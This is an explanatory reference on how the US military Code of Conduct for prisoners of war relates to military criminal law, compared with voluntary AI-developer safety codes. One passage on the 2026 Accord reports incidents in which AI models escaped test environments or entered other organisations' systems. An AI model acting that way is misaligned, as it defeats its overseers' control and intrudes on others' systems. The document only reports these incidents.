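# The US military Code of Conduct and voluntary codes for AI developers: how a code that is not law can be enforced

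## What are the two kinds of code being compared?

The Code of Conduct has six short articles on how members of the United States armed forces should behave in combat and, above all, as prisoners of war. President Dwight D. Eisenhower prescribed it for all the services on 17 August 1955 in *Executive Order 10631*, a directive that a President can issue without a vote of Congress. The order set no penalties. It stated that every service member "is expected to measure up to the standards" of the Code, and it required the services to train anyone at risk of capture.

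AI developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, have signed codes of their own since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans and, most recently, let outside auditors check their controls, usually without a legal requirement to make these promises. The comparison with the military Code is this reference's own and does not come from the works cited here. The military case is useful because it is old. For seventy-one years, the United States has had a code that carries no penalties alongside a criminal statute that carries many.

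### Korea and the 1955 committee

The Code came out of the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American troops went in under the United Nations flag, and China entered the war that autumn. The enemy captured most of the American prisoners during the winter retreat that followed. According to *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, 7,190 Americans were captured, 6,656 of them from the Army, and 2,730 died in the camps. The committee put the death rate at 38 per cent, the worst since the Revolutionary War. On one march north, 500 of 700 men died before reaching a camp. Those who arrived lived on rice and thin soup in filthy barracks, and the captors refused to let the Red Cross inspect.

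The captors wanted both military information and propaganda. They ran compulsory political classes and sorted prisoners by their response. "Progressives", who cooperated, might get tobacco and better food, and some lectured, wrote pamphlets or broadcast for the other side. "Reactionaries" refused and often stayed in the harsher camps. Interrogators pressed prisoners to confess that the United States had waged germ warfare. Of 78 men put under various forms of duress, 38 signed. Only a handful of prisoners kept completely silent under military questioning, and nearly all the rest gave more than the name, rank, service number and date of birth that the Geneva Conventions (the treaties on the treatment of war victims) require of a prisoner.

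The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War also described a collapse of leadership. The captors usually held officers apart from enlisted men and removed any natural leader who emerged. Some officers refused to take charge. In the camps where leadership broke down most, men fought over food, bullies preyed on the sick, and disease spread in the dirty conditions. The committee concluded that men had died "for lack of leadership and discipline".

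After the armistice 4,428 Americans came home, and 21 chose to stay with the Communists. Military intelligence screened everyone who returned and questioned the conduct of 565. Investigators cleared 373 of them or dropped their cases, which left 192 suspects. By 20 July 1955 courts-martial had convicted six of them, the services had discharged 68, and 112 cases were still pending.

The committee found these numbers reassuring. It pointed out that one returned prisoner in 23 was suspected of serious misconduct, whereas one American in 15 had an arrest on file with the FBI. The comparison is loose because an arrest record builds up over a lifetime and may concern something minor, while the prisoners had been in enemy hands for about three years at most. The figures do support the narrower claim that serious offences against comrades or country involved a small minority, even though almost everyone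 had given way on something under interrogation.

Charles E. Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, gave the committee its terms of reference on 17 May 1955. He asked for a "simple, easily understood code" and added that its enforcement must be just and understanding. Carter L. Burgess, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, chaired the committee of five civilian officials and five retired senior officers, which reported at the end of July.

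The hardest question for the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War was how much a prisoner may say. One camp wanted the "Spartan" rule, under which he gives only his name, rank, number and date of birth. Doctors and interrogation specialists replied that every man has a breaking point. A magazine writer proposed that prisoners sign whatever their captors gave them, and that the US government announce in advance that all such confessions were worthless. The committee thought this would endanger the prisoners. The Soviet Union and its allies had entered a reservation to the 1949 Geneva Convention under which a prisoner they convicted of war crimes would lose its protection, so a man who signed a false confession might be supplying evidence against himself. The committee settled on a series of defensive lines. A prisoner starts by giving only the four facts. If coercion forces him past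 that line, he falls back to another and resists again. On the last line, he gives up no vital military information and does nothing disloyal.

The committee judged existing military criminal law "adequate for the prosecution of misconduct cases" from Korea and did not ask for new crimes. It thought the services, which had only scattered regulations, lacked a common standard and the training to go with it. So the Code was, from the beginning, a response to the problem that prisoners had not known what their country expected of them.

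### The six articles

Presidents have amended the wording twice. Jimmy Carter changed Article V in 1977, and Reagan (1988) removed gender-specific terms, so that "an American fighting man" became "an American, fighting in the forces". The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10631* (1955) gives the current text. The Department of Defense's *Code of Conduct (CoC) Training and Education* (2001), or DoD instruction 1300.21, is a policy document for the people who run the training and the fullest official account of what the articles mean in practice.

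In Article I, service members declare that they fight in the forces that guard their country and its way of life, and that they are prepared to die defending both. According to the instruction, the article applies to all service members at all times, in battle and in captivity, though medical personnel and chaplains have some flexibility because the Geneva Conventions give them a special status.

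Article II forbids voluntary surrender, and commanders may not surrender the people under them while those people still have the means to resist. Read literally, this could require pointless deaths, so the Department of Defense distinguishes surrender from capture. Someone who cannot meaningfully resist or evade, and who would die without causing the enemy significant loss, should regard being taken in these circumstances as capture, which is no disgrace.

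Article III calls on a prisoner to keep resisting by all available means, try to escape, help others escape and accept "neither parole nor special favors". Parole here means a promise to the captor, such as not to escape or not to fight again, in return for release or looser confinement. Special favors include better food and living conditions than other prisoners have, and release ahead of those who are sick, wounded or have been held longer.

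Article IV covers relations among prisoners and is plainly a response to what happened in the Korean camps. Prisoners must keep faith with one another and give no information that could harm a comrade. The highest-ranking prisoner eligible for command, called the senior ranking officer, takes command, and everyone else must obey that person's lawful orders. This applies across services, so an Army sergeant may have to obey a Navy lieutenant. The senior prisoner cannot decline command and must organise the prisoners in secret if the captors forbid it.

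Under Article V, a prisoner must give four facts (name, rank, service number and date of birth), must evade further questions "to the utmost of my ability", and must make no statement disloyal to the United States and its allies or harmful to their cause. The 1955 text said that a prisoner was "bound to give only" the four facts. Carter's amendment changed this to "required to give", which made them closer to a minimum than a maximum. The Department of Defense allows prisoners to write letters home and to talk to their captors about health and camp administration, reasoning that nobody can spend years reciting four facts. It also keeps the committee's idea of falling back and recovering, under which a prisoner who has been forced to answer one question is still not free to answer the next.

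Under Article VI, service members remain responsible for their actions and trust in God and in the United States. The official explanation of this article brings in criminal law. Returning prisoners can expect a review of their capture and their conduct afterwards, which may lead to a commendation or an investigation. The committee also held that, in return for the standard it was proposing, the country owed its prisoners every reasonable effort to get them released. Official training adds that pay and family benefits continue during captivity.

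### The Uniform Code of Military Justice

The statute behind that review is the Uniform Code of Military Justice, or UCMJ. Congress passed it in 1950, and it forms chapter 47 of title 10 of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal law. It defines military offences and sets up the courts that try them. It still applies to service members held by an enemy.

A court-martial, one of those courts, is a criminal trial within the armed forces that a commander convenes for a particular case. In a serious case, the sentence can include dismissal from the service, long imprisonment or, for a few offences, death. The accused has a right to defence counsel. In 1955, according to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, military lawyers automatically reviewed convictions, which could then reach a court of three civilian judges appointed by the President. Unlike a statement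 of ideals, a text under which people can be imprisoned needs precise definitions and a way to contest the charge.

A punitive article is a section of the UCMJ that defines an offence a court-martial can punish, such as desertion or disobeying a lawful order. The six articles of the Code of Conduct are not punitive articles, so no prosecutor can charge a soldier simply with breaching Article III of the Code. The prosecutor has to find a punitive article that covers the same behaviour, and often there is one. Miles (1999) wrote in *Code of Conduct*, a news story for the armed forces, that the Code is neither law nor regulation but often coincides with provisions of the UCMJ on conduct in the face of the enemy and in captivity.

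### Voluntary codes for AI developers

A voluntary developer code is a set of commitments on safe AI development that a company signs or writes for itself, though no law requires it to. Four such codes are most relevant to this report.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for safety before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

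The newest voluntary code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls and outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Like the Code of Conduct, the Accord came after an embarrassment. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

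Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it to reporters as only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

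The military has used nearly the same language about its own text. Al Erickson, an official of the agency then in charge of survival training, told Miles that the Geneva Conventions are a legal guide, whereas the Code of Conduct is "a moral guide". Taken by themselves, the Code and the Accord are both morally but not legally binding. Their legal settings are very different, however. A prisoner who informs on a cellmate breaks the Code and may also face a court-martial under a separate statute after coming home. If a company signs the Accord and then skips the audit, it has broken its word, but the Accord attaches no legal consequence to that and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements.

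The soldier's code has a backing law, and the company's may not. A backing law is a binding law that punishes some of the conduct a non-binding code forbids, or that punishes breaking the code itself. The UCMJ punishes some of the conduct that the Code of Conduct forbids. Among the developers' codes, the EU Code of Practice is backed by the AI Act, while the Accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

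## Is the Code of Conduct law?

The Code of Conduct is part of a presidential order to the armed forces, and in that sense it is law, though not criminal law. Much of the confusion about its status comes from mixing up the order that contains the Code, the Department of Defense policies on how to teach it, and the statute that punishes some of the same behaviour.

### The order, the training policies and the statute

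The Code's six articles are part of Executive Order 10631. When Carter (1977) reworded Article V in *Amending the Code of Conduct for Members of the Armed Forces*, he described the articles as "attached to and made a part of" that order and cited his authority as President and commander-in-chief. The Department of Defense therefore cannot change the text on its own.

The order uses "shall" for the services' duty to train people, but only "expected" for how those people should behave. The articles are written in the first person, like an oath. Govern and Xenakis (2022) call the text a "creed" and a moral guide, which fits its grammar better than "regulation" does.

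The Code's six articles come from Order 10631, but people often mistake the Code for a Department of Defense directive. They are probably thinking of Directive 1300.7, *Training and Education To Support the Code of Conduct (CoC)* (2000), a three-page policy document that cites the order for the articles instead of reprinting them. The directive has one office set training policy, the services run the courses, and regional commanders decide how much instruction people need before they deploy. Instruction 1300.21, issued a month later, is easier to confuse with the Code because it reprints every article above an explanation. Both documents apply to the department's offices, services and commands, and neither is an order to an individual prisoner.

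The distinction matters because the department can change its own policies without the President. Although no President had changed the wording of Article V, in 1964 the department issued an earlier version of Directive 1300.7 that helped reverse parts of the original guidance on talking to interrogators, according to the Defense Review Committee (1976), which reconsidered the Code after the Vietnam War.

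Directive 1300.7 and Instruction 1300.21 no longer appear to be in force. The Department of Defense (2015) still listed them as the basis for training in the Code in February 2015, but the current list, in the department's *Common Military Training* (2020), cites Instruction O-3002.05 instead. The 2017 revision of the department's directive on recovering missing and captured personnel (Department of Defense, 2009) relies on O-3002.05 and Order 10631 and does not mention 1300.7. The department now uses the name Department of War, and its official indexes omit both documents. Directive 1300.7 is not in *DoW Directives* as of August 2026, and Instruction 1300.21 is not in *DoW Instructions* as of September 2026. None of these records includes a notice of cancellation, but together they leave little doubt that the department has replaced both documents.

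The Department of Defense's replacement, O-3002.05, *Personnel Recovery (PR) Education and Training* (2016), is a controlled document that only people with department credentials can open. Outsiders still have to rely on the 2001 instruction, though the department may now teach something different. The replacement does not affect the Code itself, which rests on the President's order.

Penalties, by contrast, originate with Congress, which used its constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces to enact the UCMJ. Presidents fill in the detail through the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, which covers procedure, maximum sentences and the official explanation of each offence. When Donald Trump amended the Manual in 2018, he cited both the UCMJ and the Constitution as his authority, according to the Federal Register's *2018 Amendments to the Manual for Courts-Martial,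 United States* (2018). Presidents edit the Manual using power that Congress has delegated, and their changes can affect the outcome of a trial. Changes to the Code are guidance from the President as commander-in-chief and cannot add a crime.

### Can an order without a penalty be law?

In *The Code of Conduct in Relation to International Law* (1966), Smith argued that the President's order and the regulations implementing it are "law" for everyone in the armed forces. Smith, an Army major who had written a thesis on the subject at the Army's law school, started from the usual definition of law as a rule issued by a legislature or sovereign that can also punish violations. Presidential orders fit this definition poorly, because a President cannot set penalties for disobeying them on his own authority, but courts and legal writers had still called them law. Smith looked to the UCMJ for penalties,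 and wrote that where it supplies none, a provision of the Code of Conduct "may exert only a moral force".

On this view, a soldier has a legal duty to follow the whole Code but can be prosecuted only for breaking some parts of it. Miles described the Code as neither law nor regulation, but was using "law" more narrowly, and the two accounts agree about what a court-martial can do. Whether the Code is called law may still matter outside the courtroom, because a commander who thinks that a returned prisoner failed in a duty can issue a reprimand or start discharge proceedings without proving a crime.

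One possible objection to Smith's conclusion is that the UCMJ makes disobedience itself a crime. Article 92 punishes anyone who violates a "lawful general order or regulation", and the President can issue general orders. If Order 10631 is one of them, every breach of the Code might also violate Article 92, and the gaps that Smith found would disappear.

The main answer to this argument is in the Manual for Courts-Martial, which cautions that Article 92 may not cover regulations that supply only general guidelines or advice. Much of the Code is that general. A court could hardly decide whether a prisoner had kept faith with his comrades or had resisted by "all means available". A prosecutor might try to base a charge on one of the few more definite passages, such as the promise to accept no parole. The word "expected" in the order would help the defence, as would decades of official statements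 that the Code is a moral standard.

The Department of Defense can mark the parts of a text to which it wants Article 92 to apply. It did so in the Joint Ethics Regulation, its rulebook on matters such as gifts and conflicts of interest, which accompanied the department's *Standards of Conduct* (1993). The department has since updated that directive, most recently as *Ethics and Standards of Conduct* (2024). In the regulation, the drafters printed some paragraphs in bold italics and designated only those as general orders, so a service member who broke one could face a court-martial. No President has marked any sentence of the Code of Conduct in this way.

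Congress could settle the question by making the Code a statute. The Defense Review Committee considered this in 1976 and advised against it. Its eleven members interviewed 50 people, including former prisoners and members of the 1955 committee, and found that some people thought the Code was already a statute, while others thought it had little or no legal authority. Some former prisoners had apparently believed they were not liable for anything they did in captivity.

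All the services opposed a statute, and so did most of the experts who testified. The committee reasoned that the Code sets a high standard, and that a prisoner who fails to meet it should try again. Such a standard is hard to enforce through criminal law. A prisoner who gives way under interrogation one day and resists the next has done roughly what the Code is meant to encourage, but if giving way were a crime, resisting later would not undo it.

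The Defense Review Committee also argued that legislation cannot effectively govern behaviour, but that training and leadership can influence it. Taken literally, this argument would also count against the UCMJ, which the committee wanted to apply to prisoners, with disciplinary proceedings against those believed to have violated it once they returned. The committee's example of a captured doctor is more persuasive. He can move freely around the camp and has many chances to escape. Article III tells prisoners to make every effort to escape, but he may decide that he ought to stay with the sick and wounded. The committee saw no conflict, because the Code is a moral guide for people who use mature judgement. A statute could make an exception for doctors, but its drafters would have to foresee this case and others like it.

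In its 2001 instruction, the Department of Defense warned that failure to adhere to the Code "may subject Service members to applicable disposition under the UCMJ". The department cannot add an article to a statute, so breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, and a disposition is "applicable" only if the same behaviour also breaks the UCMJ. Whether it does depends on which article of the Code the prisoner has broken, and how.

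### Which parts of the Code have a penalty behind them?

Neither the Code nor the UCMJ lists equivalents, so the matches in the table come from comparing the two texts. The table uses the current article numbers. Congress rearranged the punitive articles in a December 2016 law that took effect at the start of 2019. The offence in the U.S. Code's *Art. 105. Misconduct as prisoner* (2015) is now in its *§ 898. Art. 98. Misconduct as prisoner*, and aiding the enemy moved from Article 104 to Article 103b. Accounts of the Korean and Vietnam cases use the old numbers.

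| Article of the Code | What it requires | Punitive articles that may apply | What no specific offence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Serve in the country's defence and be prepared to die for it | 85 (desertion); 99 (misbehaviour before the enemy) | Belief in the cause and willingness to die |
| II | Never surrender voluntarily, or surrender a command that can still resist | 99 (including shameful surrender, running away and cowardly conduct); 100 (compelling a commander to surrender) | Giving up the attempt to evade capture, unless this amounts to desertion or misbehaviour |
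| III | Resist, try to escape, refuse parole and special favors | 98 (misconduct as a prisoner), if someone harms other prisoners to gain a favour; 103b (aiding the enemy) | Making no attempt to escape; accepting a favour that harms nobody |
| IV | Keep faith with other prisoners, take command if senior, otherwise obey | 98; 103b; 90, 91 and 92 (disobedience and dereliction of duty) | Loyalty and support beyond obeying orders |
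| V | Give the four facts, evade further questions, make no disloyal or harmful statements | 103b (giving intelligence to the enemy, or communicating without authority); 134 (disloyal statements) | Resisting questions "to the utmost" of one's ability |
| VI | Remain responsible for one's actions, trust in God and the United States | None | The whole article |

The UCMJ's penalties are most severe for battlefield offenses, and Articles 99, 100 and 103b all allow the death penalty. But Article 99 is narrower than the Code's rule on surrender. It punishes a person who "shamefully" gives up a command, unit or place that he has a duty to defend. A prosecutor charging a lone soldier for giving himself up would probably have to show something more, such as running away, throwing down his weapon or cowardice.

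Article III of the Code has the weakest legal support. No punitive article specifically makes it a crime for a prisoner not to try to escape, but one who tries after the senior officer has forbidden it may be guilty of disobedience. The Defense Review Committee thought the Code required only reasonable attempts to escape. It wanted the senior ranking officer to have complete authority over all attempts, because an impulsive one can ruin a better plan and bring punishment on everyone left behind.

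Article V raises the opposite problem, because the criminal law is broader than the Code. Article 103b of the UCMJ forbids unauthorised communication with the enemy, whether or not the information is secret. On its own, it could cover a prisoner who asks a guard for medicine. The Department of Defense avoided this result by stating in its 2001 instruction that the UCMJ permits a prisoner to give the four facts. It also allowed the letters home and talk about health mentioned earlier, and let prisoners fill in a Geneva Conventions "capture card", which records identity and may include a home address. So an official policy that creates no crimes can still help a defendant by showing that he was authorised to do what he did.

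The last column of the table slightly understates what defendants can be prosecuted for, because the UCMJ also has two catch-all offences. Article 133 punishes officers for conduct unbecoming an officer. Article 134 covers conduct by any service member that harms good order and discipline or discredits the armed forces. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that these articles were too vague to enforce. A prosecutor might use Article 134 against a prisoner who took favours openly and demoralised the camp, even if no other prisoner suffered direct harm. It would be much harder to prosecute a prisoner under Article 134 for merely losing hope and no longer planning to escape.

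### A prisoner who informs for better food

Suppose an American sergeant held prisoner in wartime tells his guards that another prisoner has a hidden radio. The guards beat the other man and start giving the sergeant meat. The sergeant has broken Article III of the Code by accepting a special favour and Article IV by harming a comrade. After the war, a prosecutor looking for a matching offence turns to Article 98 of the UCMJ.

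FindLaw's *§ 898. Art. 98. Misconduct as prisoner* gives the full offence. The sergeant was in enemy hands "in time of war", as the article requires. He must also have acted to secure favourable treatment from his captors. The meat alone does not prove this, since the guards might have rewarded him unasked, so the prosecutor needs evidence of his purpose, such as testimony from a prisoner who heard him bargaining. The beating meets the further requirement that he acted to the detriment of other prisoners. The victim could be British or a civilian, because the article protects military and civilian prisoners "of whatever nationality".

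Finally, the sergeant must have acted "without proper authority in a manner contrary to law, custom, or regulation". A prosecutor could offer Article IV, and the training based on it, as evidence that American military custom forbids informing. The Code would then help to prove part of the charge without being the charge itself. The same requirement protects people who harm their comrades by doing what custom allows. For example, guards may confine the remaining prisoners more tightly after an escape, but the Manual for Courts-Martial treats escape as authorised by custom, so the escaper has not committed this offence.

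Article 98 lets the court-martial decide the sentence and does not mention death. If the report about the radio counted as intelligence, the prosecutor could add a charge under Article 103b, which could bring the sergeant a much heavier penalty.

Small changes to the story produce different results. If the sergeant accepts extra meat after a harmless chat about football, he has taken a special favour, but Article 98 does not apply because nobody has suffered. If he reports the radio because he hates its owner and wants nothing in return, the prosecutor cannot prove that he was seeking favourable treatment. Article 103b does not require that proof and might still cover him. If the senior ranking officer has ordered everyone to stay away from the guards, the sergeant may be disobeying an order just by chatting about football.

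If the guards torture the sergeant until he reveals the radio, he can plead duress. The Department of Defense made the same moral distinction in its 2001 instruction. It called a willing collaborator's conduct "reprehensible" and told prisoners to keep such a person away from sensitive information while trying to win him back. It said a prisoner who complies only after torture should get help to recover and resist again.

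Article 98 has another gap because it applies only "in time of war". North Korea seized the US Navy ship Pueblo in 1968, when an armistice had been in force for fifteen years, and later returned 82 of its crew. An informer in such a crew would have a strong argument that Article 98 did not apply to him. The 2001 instruction extends the "spirit and intent" of the Code to hostile detention outside war, so the Code's moral standard applies even where Article 98 may not.

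### Could the senior prisoner give orders to other services?

For twenty-two years, the senior prisoner's authority under Article IV of the Code was legally doubtful over prisoners from other services. In the camps of North Vietnam, the prisoners were largely Air Force and Navy aircrew, so a prisoner's senior ranking officer often came from another service. The Defense Review Committee heard testimony in 1976 that an order from such an officer might not hold up legally.

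Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an officer of one service was the "superior commissioned officer" of someone in another only if he was "duly placed in the chain of command" over that person. A court needs this relationship to convict someone of disobeying a superior officer under Article 90. In a prison camp, however, the senior prisoner takes charge because he has the highest rank among the captives there. A Navy pilot accused of disobeying an Air Force colonel could argue that no American authority had put the colonel in command of him.

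The Code's own wording did not help much, because prisoners promise to obey "those appointed over me" and the pilot could say that nobody had appointed the colonel. Even if Article IV plainly told him to obey, the Code could not override the Manual in a criminal trial. The committee concluded that the Code implied an authority that was "not clearly supported by Law". Smith had described this difficulty in general terms ten years earlier: the order created a duty, but the penalty depended on a definition in another document.

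The Navy had already proposed an executive order on the subject in a review that ended in 1974. The committee took up the idea and recommended that the President amend the Manual. Carter (1977) did so in *Executive Order 12018*, on the same day that he changed Article V of the Code. He explained that prisoners are effectively outside the control of US military authorities and need a chain of command among themselves, and that the senior member "of all Services" must have authority over everyone imprisoned with him. Under later editions of the Manual, an officer of another service counts as a prisoner's superior if he is senior in grade and a hostile power is holding them both beyond reach of the normal chain of command. The rule excludes medical officers and chaplains.

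Carter's two orders had different legal effects. His change to Article V clarified what the country expected of a prisoner under questioning, while his change to the Manual made it easier to convict a prisoner who defied the senior officer, even though Article IV of the Code did not change.

The senior prisoner's authority still has limits. The Department of Defense told senior prisoners only to "make every effort to persuade" any civilians in the camp to accept military leadership. If the camp holds only enlisted personnel, the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war provides for an elected representative, but US policy treats that person as a spokesperson and leaves command with the senior prisoner. Article 98 also punishes a prisoner in a position of authority who maltreats others without justifiable cause.

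The senior prisoner also cannot hold a trial. The Defense Review Committee rejected a suggestion that prisoners conduct their own courts-martial, because they could not give the accused a proper defence or meet the other requirements of the UCMJ. Formal discipline has to wait until the prisoners come home, which may take years. Until then, the senior prisoner can give lawful orders but cannot legally punish anyone who ignores them.

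## How does the Code of Conduct work without penalties of its own?

In 1976 the Defense Review Committee described the Code as a standard for times when "normal processes of command and discipline are inhibited", either because communications have failed or because people have been taken prisoner. A soldier who disobeys in an ordinary unit can expect his commander to act, perhaps the same day. A prisoner's commanders cannot see what he does, and they can punish him only if he gets home and somebody reports it. Meanwhile his captors, who want him to break the Code, can reward or hurt him immediately.

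The reasons for complying therefore have to be ones that a prisoner brings into the camp or finds there.

### Training before capture

In its 2001 instruction, the Department of Defense set out three levels of training according to a person's risk of capture. Every recruit gets Level A. Level B is for people at moderate risk, such as ground combat troops and anyone working near the front line. Level C is for combat aircrews, special operations forces and military attachés, the officers who represent the armed forces at embassies.

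The levels differ mostly in how much practical method they teach beyond the text of the Code. At Level A, a recruit learns the wording of Article V and roughly what it means. At Level B, trainees also learn how interrogations unfold and how to plead a bad memory, ignorance or earlier orders to avoid answering. Level C adds ruses for when those excuses fail, and teaches how to run a secret organisation in a camp. Instructors may put trainees under realistic stress, but with close supervision to prevent abuse.

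In *The Code of Conduct and the Vietnam Prisoners of War* (1974), John McCain criticised the mock prison camps that the services' survival schools used to rehearse captivity. McCain, a Navy pilot and later a US senator, wrote the study at the National War College after spending more than five years as a prisoner in North Vietnam. He pointed out that a trainee in a mock camp knows when it will end, knows that nobody will seriously injure him, and has his friends around him most of the time. McCain wanted the time spent instead on films, lectures and case studies of real prisoners, including their failures.

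### The prisoners' own organisation

From 1965 to 1970 the North Vietnamese kept most American prisoners alone or in cells of two or three, and forbade them to communicate with each other. The prisoners communicated anyway, using a code they could tap on a wall, cough, or sweep with a broom. According to McCain, guards gave some of the harshest punishments in the camps to prisoners they caught communicating.

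The prisoners took the risk partly because an isolated man knew only what his interrogator told him about the others. Interrogators played a new arrival tapes of other Americans' statements, nearly all extracted by torture, and told him that he alone was refusing to cooperate. A prisoner who believed that the rest had given in had much less reason to hold out. A message from the next cell could correct that belief, and the prisoners also made it a rule to assume that a fellow prisoner was not cooperating until there was proof that he was.

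Communication also made command possible. The senior ranking officer could not punish anyone, but he could turn the Code's general language into instructions for a particular camp. These instructions, which the senior officers in Hanoi called "plums", included signals and agreed courses of action that let the whole camp resist together.

Special favors show why prisoners needed something more specific than the Code. Article III forbids prisoners from accepting them, but many of the "favors" offered in Hanoi were things the Geneva Conventions guaranteed to every prisoner. In 1971 and 1972, when the camp commander wanted to improve conditions, he usually started with a few men. Accepting might divide the camp, but refusing meant turning down something they were owed. The senior officer let a chosen group accept for a time, and the group gave up the favor if the other prisoners had not received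 it by then.

Escape was harder, because the guards punished other prisoners for it. In May 1969 two men got out of a Hanoi camp that the prisoners called the Zoo. The guards caught them the next morning and beat one of them to death. They then tortured men across the camps for information about other escape plans, while food and treatment got worse. The prisoners argued about what Article III now required of them. They eventually decided not to attempt escape without outside help unless a sudden chance came up, for example during a move between camps. McCain wanted the Code itself to say "every reasonable effort", but the 1976 committee thought it could make the same point in training.

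Senior officers knew that an order to follow the Code could be an order to undergo torture. Loyalty probably had a good deal to do with why men obeyed such orders, and loyalty can exist without any code. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War found that in Korea, before the Code existed, men who had served together for years nursed their sick comrades, washed their clothes, and gave their captors little cooperation. Article IV of the Code sets the same standard for prisoners who have never met.

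Loyalty had limits in Vietnam too. Between February 1968 and September 1972, the North Vietnamese released four groups of three prisoners. The prisoners' senior officers had decided that the sick and injured should go home first, then enlisted men, then officers in the order they were shot down. Some healthy, recently captured men accepted release ahead of their turn, though one Navy enlisted man left with his senior officer's permission. McCain was more troubled that a few of those who stayed cooperated more than they otherwise would have, because their captors had convinced them that a "good attitude" would put them on the next flight.

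### Breaking and recovering

Official training assumes that most prisoners will give way at some point. The Department of Defense's 2001 instruction emphasizes how soon they can "bounce back" and resist the next demand. Former prisoners told the 1976 committee much the same, and the committee concluded that this approach seemed to have worked best against interrogation.

The rule of recovery is especially useful in a code without penalties. If one forced answer counted as complete failure, a prisoner who gave one would have nothing left to protect. Under the rule, he still has a duty the next morning and a reason to think he can carry it out.

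McCain also advised giving way before reaching the breaking point. A man tortured into abject submission will often give up far more than he needed to, while one who can still think may be able to spoil what he gives. After weeks of severe treatment, one American agreed to write a confession, in which he named his fellow airmen as "Clark Kent" and "Ben Casey", characters from American comic strips. The North Vietnamese had it read at an unofficial war crimes tribunal in Stockholm, where the audience laughed. His captors punished him badly, but never made him write another statement.

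Willing collaborators could also return to the group. The 2001 instruction advises prisoners to welcome a repentant collaborator "back to the fold", because continued isolation may push him to keep collaborating. McCain described the Hanoi prisoners reaching the same conclusion from experience. An outcast has no company except his captors, so shunning him helps them. Even so, most of the former prisoners whom the Defense Review Committee interviewed were bitter that men they considered guilty of gross violations had never been held accountable.

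### What prisoners expect at home

When the services review a returned prisoner's conduct, the likely witnesses are his fellow prisoners. This gives them some influence over him that they would not have if the services never questioned them. After Korea, interviewers asked each returning prisoner about violations of military law. After Vietnam, debriefers were told to keep to intelligence matters and avoid allegations. The 1976 committee feared that avoiding allegations would weaken senior prisoners' authority in a future war. It wanted every debriefing to include a description of captivity and an instruction that anyone who knew of possible violations must report them.

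The government makes promises in return. When Eisenhower issued the Code, he declared that "No American prisoner of war will be forgotten by the United States" and assured prisoners' families that the law would continue to provide for them. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a prisoner stays eligible for promotion even if the enemy does not report holding him. The department also urges people to put their wills, debts and children's schooling in order before they are at risk, because earlier prisoners who had not done so suffered an "almost overwhelming sense of guilt". These arrangements take away some of the captor's leverage, because a prisoner who is confident that his family is safe and that his country is working for his release has less reason to bargain for his own freedom.

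But the promise to bring prisoners home can raise their value as hostages. McCain wrote that by 1972 North Vietnam was offering to return the prisoners if the United States withdrew all its troops, and millions of Americans wanted them back on almost any terms. He thought the country should do everything possible to recover its prisoners but should not let them substantially influence national policy. A government probably cannot fully do both.

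### The dispute over Article V

The 1955 committee designed Article V around a first line of resistance and further lines behind it. The committee last met in August 1958, and within a year the official teaching had become much stricter. *The U.S. Fighting Man's Code* (1959), a pamphlet for all the services, advised readers to give only their name, rank, service number and date of birth. "If you waver, you are lost!" it warned. It also compared a prisoner who talked under threat of death or torture to a man who surrendered in combat to save himself.

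For the next fifteen years, according to the Defense Review Committee, the Army, Navy and Marine Corps taught the four facts, while the Air Force taught ruses and stratagems. Teaching also varied within a service, so someone trained in 1958 had probably learned a different Article V from someone trained in 1964. Some had attended elaborate survival courses, and others had heard a poor recording of a lecture. These people ended up in the same camps, where their different ideas of their obligations often caused friction.

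The strict version also harmed individuals. Some former prisoners told the committee that it had left them unprepared, and that they felt guilty when they gave more than the four facts under extreme duress. Prisoners who had learned that wavering meant they were lost had no instructions for what to do after they wavered.

Better teaching could in principle have fixed this without changing the Code, but twenty years of explanatory guidance had not produced consistent teaching. The Army and Marine Corps had found that many trainees soon forgot the explanations and remembered, at most, some of the Code's own words, which they treated as dogma under stress. Opponents of a rewrite argued that the text had the force of a commandment, and that changing it would break faith with the men who had suffered or died upholding it. The public might also take a change as an admission that the Code had failed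 in Vietnam. The committee decided that Article V needed new wording but that training could clear up misunderstandings of the other five articles. Many members thought "bound" was archaic, and others blamed "only" for the belief that a prisoner could say nothing else.

In *Executive Order 12017*, Carter (1977) adopted the committee's wording, replacing "bound to give only" with "required to give", and gave "training divergencies" as the reason. He did not change the rest of the article, so removing "only" did not allow prisoners to talk freely with interrogators.

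McCain had argued in 1974 against relaxing the article. He wrote that most of the prisoners in North Vietnam were well-educated professionals, and that an average infantryman would find it much harder to invent a cover story or judge which facts were harmless, especially when exhausted and in pain. Such a soldier needed a firm position to hold and return to. McCain also thought it odd to expect a soldier to die in battle before surrendering but to lower the standard once he was a prisoner. Yet he read the old wording as allowing a man to fall back under torture, and the committee wanted the new wording to convey the same thing. He and the committee mainly disagreed about whether the word "only" helped prisoners hold a firm position or punished them for leaving it.

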